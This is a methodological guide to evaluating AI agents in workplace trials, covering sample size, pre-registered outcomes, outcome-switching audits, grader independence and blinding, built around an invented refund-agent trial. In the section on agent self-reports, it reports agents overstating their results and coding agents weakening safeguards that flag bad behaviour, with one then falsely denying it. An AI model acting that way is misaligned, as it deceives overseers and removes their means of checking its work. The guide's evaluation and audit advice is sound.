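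The latest study avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make the same program run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants couldn't withhold tasks because there was only one, but using a single task also means the result may not carry over to other work. The pilot also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

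Operators can also randomize who gets the agent first, as one of Paskov and colleagues' experts recommends. Firms often introduce a new tool in stages because they can't give it to everyone at once. Those still waiting form a comparison group, and they may be more willing to take part because they will get the agent later. The retailer could give the agent to 100 randomly chosen workers in March and to the other 100 in April.

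### How many workers and how many cases

The refund trial's 4,000 graded decisions are clustered by worker, and some workers are better than others, so the decisions provide less information than 4,000 independent ones. The intra-worker correlation measures how alike one worker's decisions are. It is 0 if decisions by the same worker are no more alike than decisions by different workers, and 1 if each worker is either always right or always wrong.

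The design effect is the factor by which correlation among a worker's cases increases the variance of the estimate. With *m* graded cases per worker and a correlation of *ρ*, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For 20 cases and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each group's 2,000 cases give about as much precision as 1,026 independent ones.

If about 70% of decisions are right, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,026), or about 2.02 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 × 2.02, or about 5.7 points. Ignoring the clustering would give 4.1 points.

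The retailer can improve on this in several ways, and grading more cases per worker is not the most efficient.

| Design | Cases to grade | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 workers, 20 cases each | 4,000 | 5.7 points |
| 200 workers, 60 cases each | 12,000 | 4.7 points |
| 400 workers, 20 cases each | 8,000 | 4.0 points |
| 200 workers, 40 cases each before launch and 40 after | 16,000 | 3.6 points |
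| 200 workers, 20 cases each, half with the agent | 4,000 | 4.0 points |

Doubling the number of workers helps more than tripling the number of cases per worker, and it requires less grading. Additional cases from the same worker mostly repeat what the first ones showed. With 200 workers, the minimum detectable effect would stay above 4 points even if the retailer graded an unlimited number of cases per worker.

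Cases from before launch avoid this limit because they let the analysis adjust for how good each worker already was. The figure of 3.6 points is based on the assumption that differences between workers are stable from month to month. If they aren't, the gain will be smaller.

The last design randomly assigns requests instead of workers, so each worker handles some with the agent and some without, as METR's programmers did with their tasks. It needs the least grading, provided the agent helps all workers about equally. However, workers may apply what they learn from the agent to the requests they handle alone, which would hide part of its effect. The design also can't show how a job changes when someone supervises an agent all day.

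Assigning whole teams instead of individual workers increases the minimum detectable effect. Suppose the 200 workers form ten teams, and decisions by different workers in the same team have a correlation of just 0.02. If the retailer assigned five teams to the agent and five to the usual tools, the minimum detectable effect would be at least 12 points. Schools and clinics often have to assign whole classes or sites, so the number of classes or sites matters more than the number of students or patients.

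All these figures depend on the correlation, which the retailer won't know at first. With 20 cases per worker, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.4 points if the correlation were 0.01 and 6.9 points if it were 0.10. The retailer should estimate the correlation from old cases before registering. The entry should include this estimate, along with the assumed baseline accuracy, the number of workers, the cases per worker, the significance threshold and the chance of detection, so that a reader can check the calculation in a few minutes. The retailer should also allow for some workers leaving.

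### The smallest effect worth detecting

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest effect a study can reliably detect. Whether it is small enough depends on the smallest effect that would change somebody's decision, which the team has to work out separately. Many registrations omit this second figure and give only the minimum detectable effect for the available sample.

The retailer can work out the smallest effect worth detecting from its costs. Suppose the agent costs $0.60 per request, and a wrong decision costs an average of $15 in mistaken refunds, repeat calls and lost customers. If the agent saves no labour, it pays for itself when it prevents at least 4 wrong decisions per 100 requests (0.60 / 15 = 0.04), so the smallest effect worth detecting is 4 percentage points. The trial as planned would have only about a 51% chance of detecting an effect that size, so the retailer should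 choose one of the designs in the table that can detect 4 points or less.

When clinics and schools can't put a price on a mistake, they can ask the people who will make the decision what gain would justify the disruption, and record the answer before anyone sees results. Standard effect-size labels are a poor substitute for that answer. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 standard deviations small, but in the refund trial it would be about 9 points, more than twice what the retailer needs.

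Basing the sample size on the effect that a vendor or an early pilot reported is also a mistake. Early results are often too high, for the reasons that Allcott found and because of publication bias. Suppose the vendor advertises a gain of 10 points. A trial with about 64 workers and 20 cases each would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that large. If the true gain is 4 points, the chance falls to about 20%. A measured gain would also have to be at least 7 points to be significant in such a small trial, so any significant result would overstate the true gain by at least 75%.

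If the retailer can't recruit enough workers or grade enough cases, it can look for a second retailer to join the trial, which would also help show whether the effect varies between firms. Otherwise it can run the trial anyway and state in the registration that the trial can't reliably detect a 4-point gain. The result may still be useful to someone who later combines several trials, but the retailer shouldn't present a non-significant result as evidence that the agent makes no difference.

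Many operators buy agents to save labour and would be content if quality stayed the same. If the refund agent costs $0.60 per request but saves $1.20 of a worker's time, the retailer saves money overall unless accuracy falls by more than 4 points. The trial must then rule out a fall of that size, which takes about as many workers as detecting a gain of 4 points. Before the trial, the retailer should register the largest fall it would accept, because afterwards a manager who likes the savings may accept whatever fall the trial found.

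## Fixing the outcomes and detecting outcome switching

A promise to accept no more than a 4-point fall in accuracy binds the retailer only if it has also registered how it defines accuracy. If the team can decide afterwards which cases count, or how long to wait for complaints, it can still pick its result. Outcome switching means dropping, adding, redefining or re-ranking outcomes after registration without disclosing the change. It can happen by accident, and it is hard to spot when the registration is vague, because many different results would fit it.

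### What makes an outcome fully specified

An outcome has six parts. The table fills them in for two outcomes in the refund trial.

| Part | Accuracy | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Whether refund decisions follow company policy | Whether the decision settled the customer's problem |
| Instrument | Graders using the marking guide in Attachment D | The support platform's contact log |
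| Unit | One request, marked right or wrong | One request, with or without a later contact |
| Time window | Decisions in the four weeks after launch | Contacts about the same order within seven days |
| How cases combine | Percentage right of 20 random cases per worker, averaged over workers | Percentage of each worker's requests, averaged over workers |
| Rank | Primary | Secondary |

The time window for an outcome is easy to leave unspecified. In the Alibaba agent trial, Wang and colleagues counted a repeat contact if the customer came back about the same problem within seven days. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a different Alibaba tool, which suggests replies to support workers, and used three days for its main measure and ten minutes for another. All three windows are reasonable, but a customer who complains about a missing refund on the fifth day counts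 as a failure under the seven-day window but not under the three-day one.

A long window can also run past the end of the trial. For chats on 31 August, the last day of the agent trial, the seven-day window ended in September, after Alibaba had given the agent to everyone. The plan should state whether such cases count.

Teams should also register the scale on which they will report a result. Wang and colleagues analysed the logarithm of chat duration and read the estimates as percentages, which works only for small changes. The 16.8% fall they report for chats that suited the agent is actually about 15%. They report a 64.6% fall for chats that the agent finished alone, but the estimate of −0.646 on the log scale corresponds to a fall of about 48%.

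### Three headlines from one experiment

The 17-day Alibaba trial shows how much a trial's findings can depend on the choice of outcome. The table gives the trial's main results, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Chats | Duration | Repeat contacts, in percentage points | Rating, out of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −3% (−4 to −2) | +0.3 (−0.5 to +1.1) | +0.06 (−0.01 to +0.12) |
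| Suited to the agent (5.8%) | −15% (−21 to −10) | +2.3 (−0.6 to +5.2) | −0.41 (−0.64 to −0.19) |
| Not suited (94.2%) | −2% (−3 to −0.4) | +0.2 (−0.6 to +1.0) | +0.09 (+0.03 to +0.16) |

A press officer could write three headlines from this table, and each would have a significant result behind it:

- "AI agent speeds up customer service with no loss of quality" (all chats)
- "Customers give AI agent lower marks" (chats suited to the agent)
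- "AI agent frees staff to give better service" (the other chats)

The paper doesn't mention a registration or a pre-analysis plan, although a registry could hold an entry it doesn't cite. Nothing in it suggests that anyone switched an outcome. Wang and colleagues report all nine results, including a drop in ratings that Alibaba probably didn't want. But they treat duration, ratings and repeat contacts as equally important, so a reader can't tell which they would have named as the main outcome beforehand.

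The trial can't rule out that the agent left noticeably more problems unsolved, because the interval for repeat contacts extends to a rise of about five percentage points for chats suited to the agent. The result also depends on how the chats are averaged. The main analysis averages each worker's chats by day. Wang and colleagues disclose that when they averaged by hour instead, as a check, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The plan should fix the level of averaging, because a less careful team could have run both versions and published only the one it preferred.

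Ratings have a different weakness, because customers rated only 17% of chats. The share was similar in the two groups, which rules out the simplest kind of bias, but the customers who leave ratings may not be typical. Customers rated about 23% of the chats that Alibaba's software flagged for frustration, combined with similar chats that humans handled from the start. They rated about 16% of the chats that the agent finished alone, combined with their human counterparts. Unhappy customers therefore seem more likely to leave a rating. A team that registers ratings as an outcome should state the response rate it expects and pair the ratings with a measure that exists for every case.

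### Correcting for several tests

Three outcomes for two kinds of chat make six tests. If they were independent and the agent had no effect, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶).

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with six tests each p-value must be at or below 0.05 / 6 ≈ 0.0083. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, even if the outcomes are correlated.

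Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 6, the next with 0.05 / 5, then 0.05 / 4, and so on. The analyst stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts that result and all later ones as non-significant. The table applies both methods to the Alibaba trial, with p-values calculated from the rounded published estimates.

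| Result | p-value | Passes Bonferroni (0.0083) | Holm's threshold | Passes Holm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, suited chats | below 0.0001 | Yes | 0.0083 | Yes |
| Rating, suited chats | 0.0003 | Yes | 0.0100 | Yes |
| Rating, other chats | 0.006 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes |
| Duration, other chats | 0.010 | No | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Repeat contacts, suited chats | 0.13 | No | 0.0250 | No |
| Repeat contacts, other chats | 0.62 | No | Not reached | No |

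With hourly averages, only the two strongest results would remain significant under Holm's method. The faster service and lower ratings in the agent's own chats are therefore well supported, but the improvement in the other chats is less certain.

Researchers choose how many tests to correct for. If they also count the results for all chats, there are nine tests, the Bonferroni threshold falls to 0.0056, and the higher ratings in the other chats become borderline. The plan therefore has to list which tests the correction covers.

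Corrections for multiple comparisons make real effects harder to detect. If the retailer treated six outcomes as equally important and used the Bonferroni threshold, the refund trial's minimum detectable effect on accuracy would rise from 5.7 to about 7.0 points. The retailer would do better to name one primary outcome, test it at the full 5% level, and apply Holm's method to the secondary outcomes.

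A summary index also reduces the number of tests, by combining several outcomes into one. For each outcome, the analyst subtracts the comparison group's mean and divides by that group's standard deviation, reversing the sign if a lower number is better. The index is the average of these scores. It suits several measures of the same thing, such as three survey questions about satisfaction.

An index is a poor choice when an agent may improve one outcome and worsen another. If refunds become 0.3 standard deviations faster and 0.3 less accurate, an index of the two shows no effect. Outcomes in the Alibaba agent's own chats also moved in opposite directions. A retailer can't compare an index with the price of the agent, because the index isn't in dollars or percentage points. If a team uses an index anyway, it should register the components and their weights, and report each component separately.

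### Measures that people can game

Vendors and managers like to report how much staff use a tool, because the platform counts it automatically. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this count can be. The study covers a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 employees an AI assistant for looking up internal information. The assistant isn't an agent, but an operator could set the same kind of usage target for one.

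Only 14.8% of employees tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required 200 queries a month and threatened to fine those who repeatedly fell short. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once. But 12% of active users submitted exactly 200 queries in a month, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of each month, and 31% of them were exact repeats or unrelated to work.

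In July the company halved the target. Its branches adopted the change at different times, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%. About 26 of those 29 were repeated or off-task queries, and the fall in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero. Sales per salesperson rose by about 7%.

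The sales figure is less certain than the rest because it comes from eight branches and nobody randomised when they switched. Even so, anyone judging the assistant by its query count would have thought July's change was a setback.

Usage should therefore not be a primary outcome. It is still useful for describing how much of the treatment people received, as long as the team registers any targets, fines or bonuses attached to it.

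The same goes for any measure that affects someone's pay. At Alibaba, workers earned a quality bonus on chats that didn't suit the agent, while their pay for chats that suited it apparently depended only on volume. That may be one reason workers with the agent gave more attention to the other chats.

An agent's developer can also tune it towards a registered measure. If the retailer judges the refund agent by the share of requests it closes without help, the developer can make it hand over fewer difficult cases. Measuring a second outcome that would get worse as a result, such as repeat contacts, makes this visible.

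### Harm, cost and work shifted to others

Most teams will think to measure speed and quality on their own. A registration should also include at least one outcome for harm, one for cost and one for work that the agent passes to other people.

Averages can hide harm to a small share of users. Of the 11,069 supervised chats that Wang and colleagues examined in the Alibaba trial, the software transferred 954 to a human because the customer had become frustrated. Those chats had ratings 0.93 points lower and a repeat-contact rate 6 percentage points higher than similar chats that humans handled throughout. This evidence is weaker than the trial's main results because it relies on matching chats after the fact, but it suggests that much of the harm fell on a small group of customers.

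For the refund trial, the retailer could define a serious error as wrongly refusing a refund of more than $100, or paying one to a known fraudster. Such errors are rare, so the graded sample may miss them. If graders found none among the agent group's 2,000 cases, the true rate could still be about 0.15% (3 / 2,000, a standard approximation for independent cases), or 150 serious errors in 100,000 requests. The retailer should also search all the trial's requests for signs of serious error, such as successful appeals and fraud reports.

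A study's report should include harms whether or not they are statistically significant, with uncertainty intervals and without a correction for multiple testing. The correction reduces false alarms but makes real harms easier to miss, which is usually the worse error.

Cost should cover everything the operator pays per request, including computing, supervision and correcting mistakes. Chat duration is a poor substitute because customers' chats can get shorter while a worker spends just as long watching the agent.

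Shifted work is the easiest drawback to overlook, because it often appears in another team's figures. About 65% of the supervised Alibaba chats ended up with a human. Chats that the software transferred for technical reasons lasted about 21% longer than similar chats that a human handled from the start, and transferred chats with frustrated customers lasted about 50% longer. The refund trial should record the fraud team's hours per 1,000 requests in each group, and how often customers had to explain their problem again. Otherwise the retailer could miss a bottleneck like the one Chen and Stratton found among code reviewers.

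### How often published outcomes differ from registered ones

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published in six weeks of late 2015. For each trial, one researcher listed every outcome in the protocol from before the trial began, or in the registry entry if there was no such protocol. The researcher then searched the article and its appendices for each outcome and noted any new ones. A second person checked the work, and a senior academic repeated it. If the article disclosed a change, the outcome counted as correctly reported.

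Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. The articles reported 74 of the 97 registered primary outcomes (76%) as primary, and 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

All five journals were listed as endorsers of CONSORT, the main set of rules for reporting randomised trials. CONSORT requires authors to disclose changes to outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, after an average of 150 days.

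Editors at two journals replied that they lacked space for every registered outcome, although their articles had included new ones. The *New England Journal*'s editors suggested that readers could compare the documents themselves, which took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* wrote that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship". They were right that early plans can be wrong, but CONSORT allows changes as long as authors disclose them.

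In a companion paper, Goldacre and colleagues analysed replies from 20 teams of trial authors. Some believed it was enough to fix outcomes before unlocking the data, even if the trial had been running for years. Others referred to protocols that the public couldn't see.

One team objected to counting the same questionnaire at several time points as several outcomes. That is a fair criticism of the 5.4 average, which would be lower if each questionnaire counted once. But a team that measures depression at six time points can report only the most favourable result, so the plan still has to name the time point that matters.

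COMPare found that undisclosed changes were common, but Goldacre and colleagues didn't test whether the changes favoured significant results. They cite an earlier review in which eight studies had looked at this, and switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced the version of CONSORT they used. Under the new version, authors should report where readers can find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan.

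In *Beyond Publication Bias*, a newer audit from economics, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) looked for results from trials in the American Economic Association's registry eight to nine years after registration. They found results for only 42% of the registered hypotheses. The sample included more than 5,000 hypotheses from 318 studies, according to the abstract.

The 42% uses a generous definition. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues specified in their own pre-analysis plan that an estimate counted if it appeared anywhere in the public record, even in a modified form that the coders judged consistent with the original hypothesis. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2025) presented earlier results from the audit, after coding 230 studies, and found that only 27% of hypotheses had results without any modification. Studies with a pre-analysis plan reported about the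 same share as those without one.

Unfinished projects explain only part of the gap. Among studies that had produced a paper, 49% of the hypotheses were still missing. In 31% of those cases, the paper covered the relevant groups and the outcome but not the registered comparison between the groups. The audit counts omissions but not new outcomes, so it can't show how often economists replace one outcome with another.

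### Comparing a paper with its registration, line by line

Both audits followed much the same procedure, and anyone who can read a registry entry can use it:

1. Find the last version of the registration from before the first case, using the registry's history tab. The current version may already include the changes. If there are several documents, check that they agree. One COMPare trial had three different sets of outcomes in two registries and a protocol.
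2. Before reading the results, give each registered outcome its own row and split it into the six parts.
3. Search the paper and its appendices for each outcome, using synonyms. The two coding errors that readers found in COMPare's 756 discrepancies both involved results that the authors had described in different words.
4. Add a row for every outcome in the paper that isn't in the registration.
5. Label each row as matching, changed, missing, added or impossible to judge, and note whether the paper discloses any difference.
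6. Have a second person repeat the work, then send the table to the authors and publish it with their answers.

The table does this for an invented paper about the refund trial.

| Registered | In the paper | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Primary: percentage of decisions right, 20 random cases per worker | The same, without the borderline cases | Changed, not disclosed |
| Secondary: repeat contact within seven days | Repeat contact within three days | Changed, not disclosed |
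| Secondary: total cost per request, in dollars | The same | Matching |
| Harm: wrongly refused refunds of more than $100 | Nothing | Missing, not disclosed |
| Shifted work: fraud team's hours per 1,000 requests | Not measured, because the team's log failed | Missing, disclosed |
| Nothing | Customer rating, described as a main result | Added, not disclosed |

A reader should ask the authors for results for the original version of each changed outcome. The change matters a great deal if accuracy rises by 6 points without the borderline cases and by 1 point with them, but it hardly matters if the figures are 6 and 5. Neither case proves that anyone meant to mislead.

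The procedure fails when the registration is vague. If the retailer registers only "service quality", readers can't judge any row about quality, and the paper will look more faithful to its registration than one with a precise registration and a single disclosed change. Readers should treat an outcome they can't check as a fault in the registration.

Few people check whether a paper's outcomes match the registered ones. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The free software it describes, also called RegCheck, finds the relevant passages in a study's registration and paper, and a language model then judges whether they match. In an example using a made-up drug trial, the software detects that the primary outcome changed from average blood sugar to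 the share of patients below a threshold.

RegCheck provides quotations with each judgement so that a person can check it. Checking is necessary because small changes in the wording of a request can alter a model's answer, and the evaluation of RegCheck's accuracy is still under way. RegCheck also returns "insufficient evidence" when it can't find an outcome, which may mean only that the outcome is in a supplement nobody uploaded. An operator with confidential documents can run the software on its own computers.

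The study's author is usually the best person to fill in the table, because they know where everything is, but they may need prompting. In an experiment, Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues emailed economists about their missing results. A general appeal with a blank form did not increase the share of hypotheses with results. Sending a form already filled in with what the auditors had found raised it by about 6 percentage points, and adding an offer of research assistance made no further difference. A retailer that commissions a study could therefore fill in the left-hand column on the day of registration and require the research team to complete the rest before it accepts the report.

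## Who grades the agent's work

A paper can match its registration on every point and still be wrong about the agent if the grader marked the agent's refund decisions too leniently. A grader is independent if they gain nothing from the result and were not chosen, paid or instructed by anyone who gains from it. Few graders in recent studies of agents meet this definition, and those who come closest are usually the slowest and most expensive.

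### Five kinds of grader

The table lists graders from least to most independent, with invented prices for grading the refund trial's 4,000 cases. A person needs five minutes per case, or 333 hours in all. Staff cost $30 an hour and experts $90, and an outside body charges $10,000 to find and manage the experts.

| Grader | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Nothing | Can describe failed work as a success |
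| A model from the same developer | $200 | Can share the agent's misunderstandings and favour its style |
| The operator's staff | $10,000 | May fear the agent or have argued for buying it |
| Experts whom the developer pays | $30,000 | May want the developer to hire them again |
| Experts whom an outside party chooses | $40,000 | May not know the operator's policy or see all the evidence |

If $40,000 is too much, grading fewer cases is usually better than picking a less independent grader. Grading 10 cases per worker instead of 20 halves the cost of the experts' time and raises the minimum detectable effect only from 5.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Readers can see the loss of precision in the confidence interval, but they couldn't detect a grader's bias from any of the published figures.

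### The agent's own report

Agents usually finish a job by describing what they did. An operator that copies those descriptions into its statistics lets the agent grade its own work.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tested how far such descriptions can be trusted. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, which readers can tell only because they can compare each write-up with a measured gain.

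Agents can also misreport what they did. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour, and that one of them then falsely denied doing so. In the refund trial, the agent's note that it paid a customer should count only if the payment system shows the payment, and its opinion that the customer deserved the money shouldn't count at all.

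### Models from the same developer

A second model can read thousands of cases overnight, and developers already use their own models this way. For a January report, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts of people using Claude, including how successful Claude had been. A transcript ends when the conversation does, so it can't show whether the advice later proved wrong.

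Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) applies a similar approach to the company's own research. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to the tasks, and a separate Claude model then rated each task on a scale from no AI to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

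Using a separate model guards against mistakes by the first one, but two models from the same developer may well misjudge the same tasks. It is also hard to say which result would serve Anthropic's interests. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down, and a high figure could help either the share sale or the case for slowing down.

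OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), dated 18 November, uses a different measure, the share of delegated research tasks that its agents complete without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that OpenAI had updated its method and that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

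The best evidence on who judged completion is an earlier report with the same main title, which OpenAI published on 6 September. That report used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines each session and labels whether the agent succeeded. The classifier presumably ran on one of OpenAI's own models, and a model most likely judged completion for the November figures too.

Three features of the September method matter to anyone who wants to copy it:

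- OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", such as evidence that the code ran. This makes each label more reliable but leaves out work that is hard to check.
- It dropped cases where the classifier was uncertain. Suppose the classifier can't decide 30 of 100 tasks and finds 32 successes among the other 70. The published rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%, even if every label is correct.
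- Success did not mean unaided success. People had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

An agent may also finish a task but do it poorly. Researchers OpenAI interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI.

### Whether models favour their own family

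*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al., 2025) compared nine model graders with human experts on more than 5,000 answers. After adjustment for answer quality as judged by the humans, some graders, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still gave higher scores to their own answers and to those from other models in their family.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested graders on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. In the harmful cases, the grader had answered the question wrongly itself and tended to prefer its own wrong answer. Letting graders reason at length before deciding reduced this problem.

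This second result is a problem for the refund trial. If the agent misreads a clause about late returns, a grader from the same family may misread it too and mark the decision correct. The models in these studies are old, so an operator has to measure the bias of whichever grader it uses.

Using a grader from another developer helps only partly, because model graders give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after adjusting for ability. The mistakes of different developers' models have also become more alike as the models have improved, so a panel of three models may provide much less than three independent opinions.

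Operators could instead let a model grade everything and use a small sample of human labels to correct its bias. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) shows that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In practice, the reduction was even smaller.

A team that uses a model grader anyway should register it in as much detail as it does the agent. Vaccaro's template also calls for a rule on what to do when the grader refuses or graders disagree. Because regrading is easy, the team should specify how many times the grader will run.

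### Staff and paid experts

The retailer's staff know the refund policy better than any outsider. But they may also recognise a colleague's case notes, worry that they will lose their jobs if the agent does well, or report to the manager who bought the agent. Some of these pressures could raise the agent's grades and others could lower them, so staff won't necessarily be too generous.

Staff should grade individual cases rather than estimate how much the agent helps overall. Anthropic used a survey of its staff as evidence in a February 2026 risk report, and METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. Its objections included the small sample, the survey's framing and how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The calibration problem had also appeared in METR's first trial with programmers.

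Experts paid by the developer are more skilled and have no job at the retailer to protect. But the developer can pick experts known to like its products, write the marking guide, and decline to rehire anyone who graded harshly. Sponsorship bias in drug trials is a reason to take this risk seriously. A flat fee paid before grading starts keeps that payment from depending on the grades, but the developer can still influence the results in these other ways.

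Even careful human graders may miss an agent's mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation leaves agents with the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and that these may not look like human mistakes. The paper is about agents doing safety research, but a similar argument applies to refunds. If the retailer tries 40 sets of instructions and keeps the one whose decisions its graders liked best, it selects partly for good decisions and partly for decisions that impress those graders. The people who graded the pilot should therefore not grade the trial.

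### Experts whom an outsider chooses

Outside graders still need the right knowledge. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results.

Those authors knew the problems thoroughly and had no reason to flatter the agents. They may have been biased against them, since they had already answered the questions in their own way. Two cases are also too few to establish a failure rate. Even if such authors accepted an agent's work half the time, they would reject both results one time in four.

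Relying on a developer for access can limit even a grader who takes no money. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents what METR found after Anthropic invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

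According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies have given it access and computing credit. Anthropic still chose METR and decided what METR could publish. METR handled this well by negotiating the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Any outside grader who works with confidential cases should ask for the same terms before starting.

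Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. How independent they are will depend on who selects them and whether Anthropic can remove them.

### Outcomes that need no grader

Some outcomes appear in the records without anyone having to judge quality, such as a retailer reversing a refusal after a customer appeals, a bank clawing back a payment, or the same customer returning within a week. These outcomes are easy to collect, cover every case and don't depend on how well the agent writes.

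The main weakness of appeals is that they usually catch mistakes in only one direction. Customers appeal against wrongly refused refunds but seldom complain about money they shouldn't have received. Suppose that in every 100 requests, workers wrongly refuse 15 and wrongly pay 15. If one in five wrongly refused customers wins an appeal, three of the workers' decisions are reversed. An agent that wrongly refuses 5 and wrongly pays 30 has only one decision reversed, although it makes 35 mistakes and the workers make 30.

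When a study counts reversals on appeal, whoever decides the appeals is also grading the agent. If the agent decides them itself, a low reversal rate may only mean that it sticks to its first answer. Persuasive refusals from the agent could also discourage customers from appealing. Researchers should state in the plan who decides appeals, keep that the same in both groups, and audit payments as well as counting reversals.

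Software and mathematics have stronger automatic checks, but these are limited too. A program can pass every test and still fail at something nobody tested. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Proofs in ordinary manuscripts don't go through a proof checker. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

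### Blind grading

Blind grading means graders don't know whether the agent or the comparison group produced a piece of work. Medicine has the most evidence on whether this matters, and its two best-known studies disagree.

*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors' judgments of the same outcomes in 21 trials. The outcomes were mostly subjective, such as how well a patient could function. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 36% on average (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). Misjudging a few patients per trial was enough to cause this exaggeration.

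*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020) compared different trials of similar treatments, using 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. It found no evidence of an average difference in estimated treatment effects between trials with and without blinding. Not blinding the assessors of subjective outcomes was estimated to exaggerate the effect by 14%, but the interval ran from a 34% exaggeration to a 15% understatement.

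The first study gives stronger evidence about graders because its blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same trials, whereas unblinded trials may differ from blinded ones in many other ways. But researchers who use both kinds of assessor may be the ones who already expect a problem. The two estimates are compatible, since their intervals overlap a good deal. Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding as a safeguard.

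Even the smaller estimate would matter to the retailer. If the agent had no effect and 70% of decisions were right, a 36% exaggeration would make accuracy appear to be about 78%, and a 14% exaggeration would make it appear to be 73%. Nobody knows whether bias in grading refunds is similar in size, or even in direction, because some graders may be harsher on work they know an AI did.

Removing the agent's name is rarely enough to blind a grader. An agent may write notes of similar length, cite the policy clause every time, make no spelling mistakes and finish within seconds at three in the morning. After a few dozen cases, most graders would probably recognize which work was the agent's.

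The retailer can put every case from both groups into the same form, showing the request, the order history, the amount paid and a short reason, without names or times. This works because a refund decision is right or wrong regardless of how politely the agent explained it. If the study measures the wording itself, for example in customer messages, the team can't remove it. Rewriting all the messages in one style would help hide the source, but it might correct mistakes or introduce new ones.

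Researchers usually test blinding by asking graders to guess where each case came from. Bang's blinding index, which medical researchers use, is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, calculated separately for each group. If graders guess correctly for 50% of the agent's cases, wrongly for 20%, and answer "don't know" for the rest, the index is 0.3. Random guessing gives about 0, and perfect recognition gives 1.

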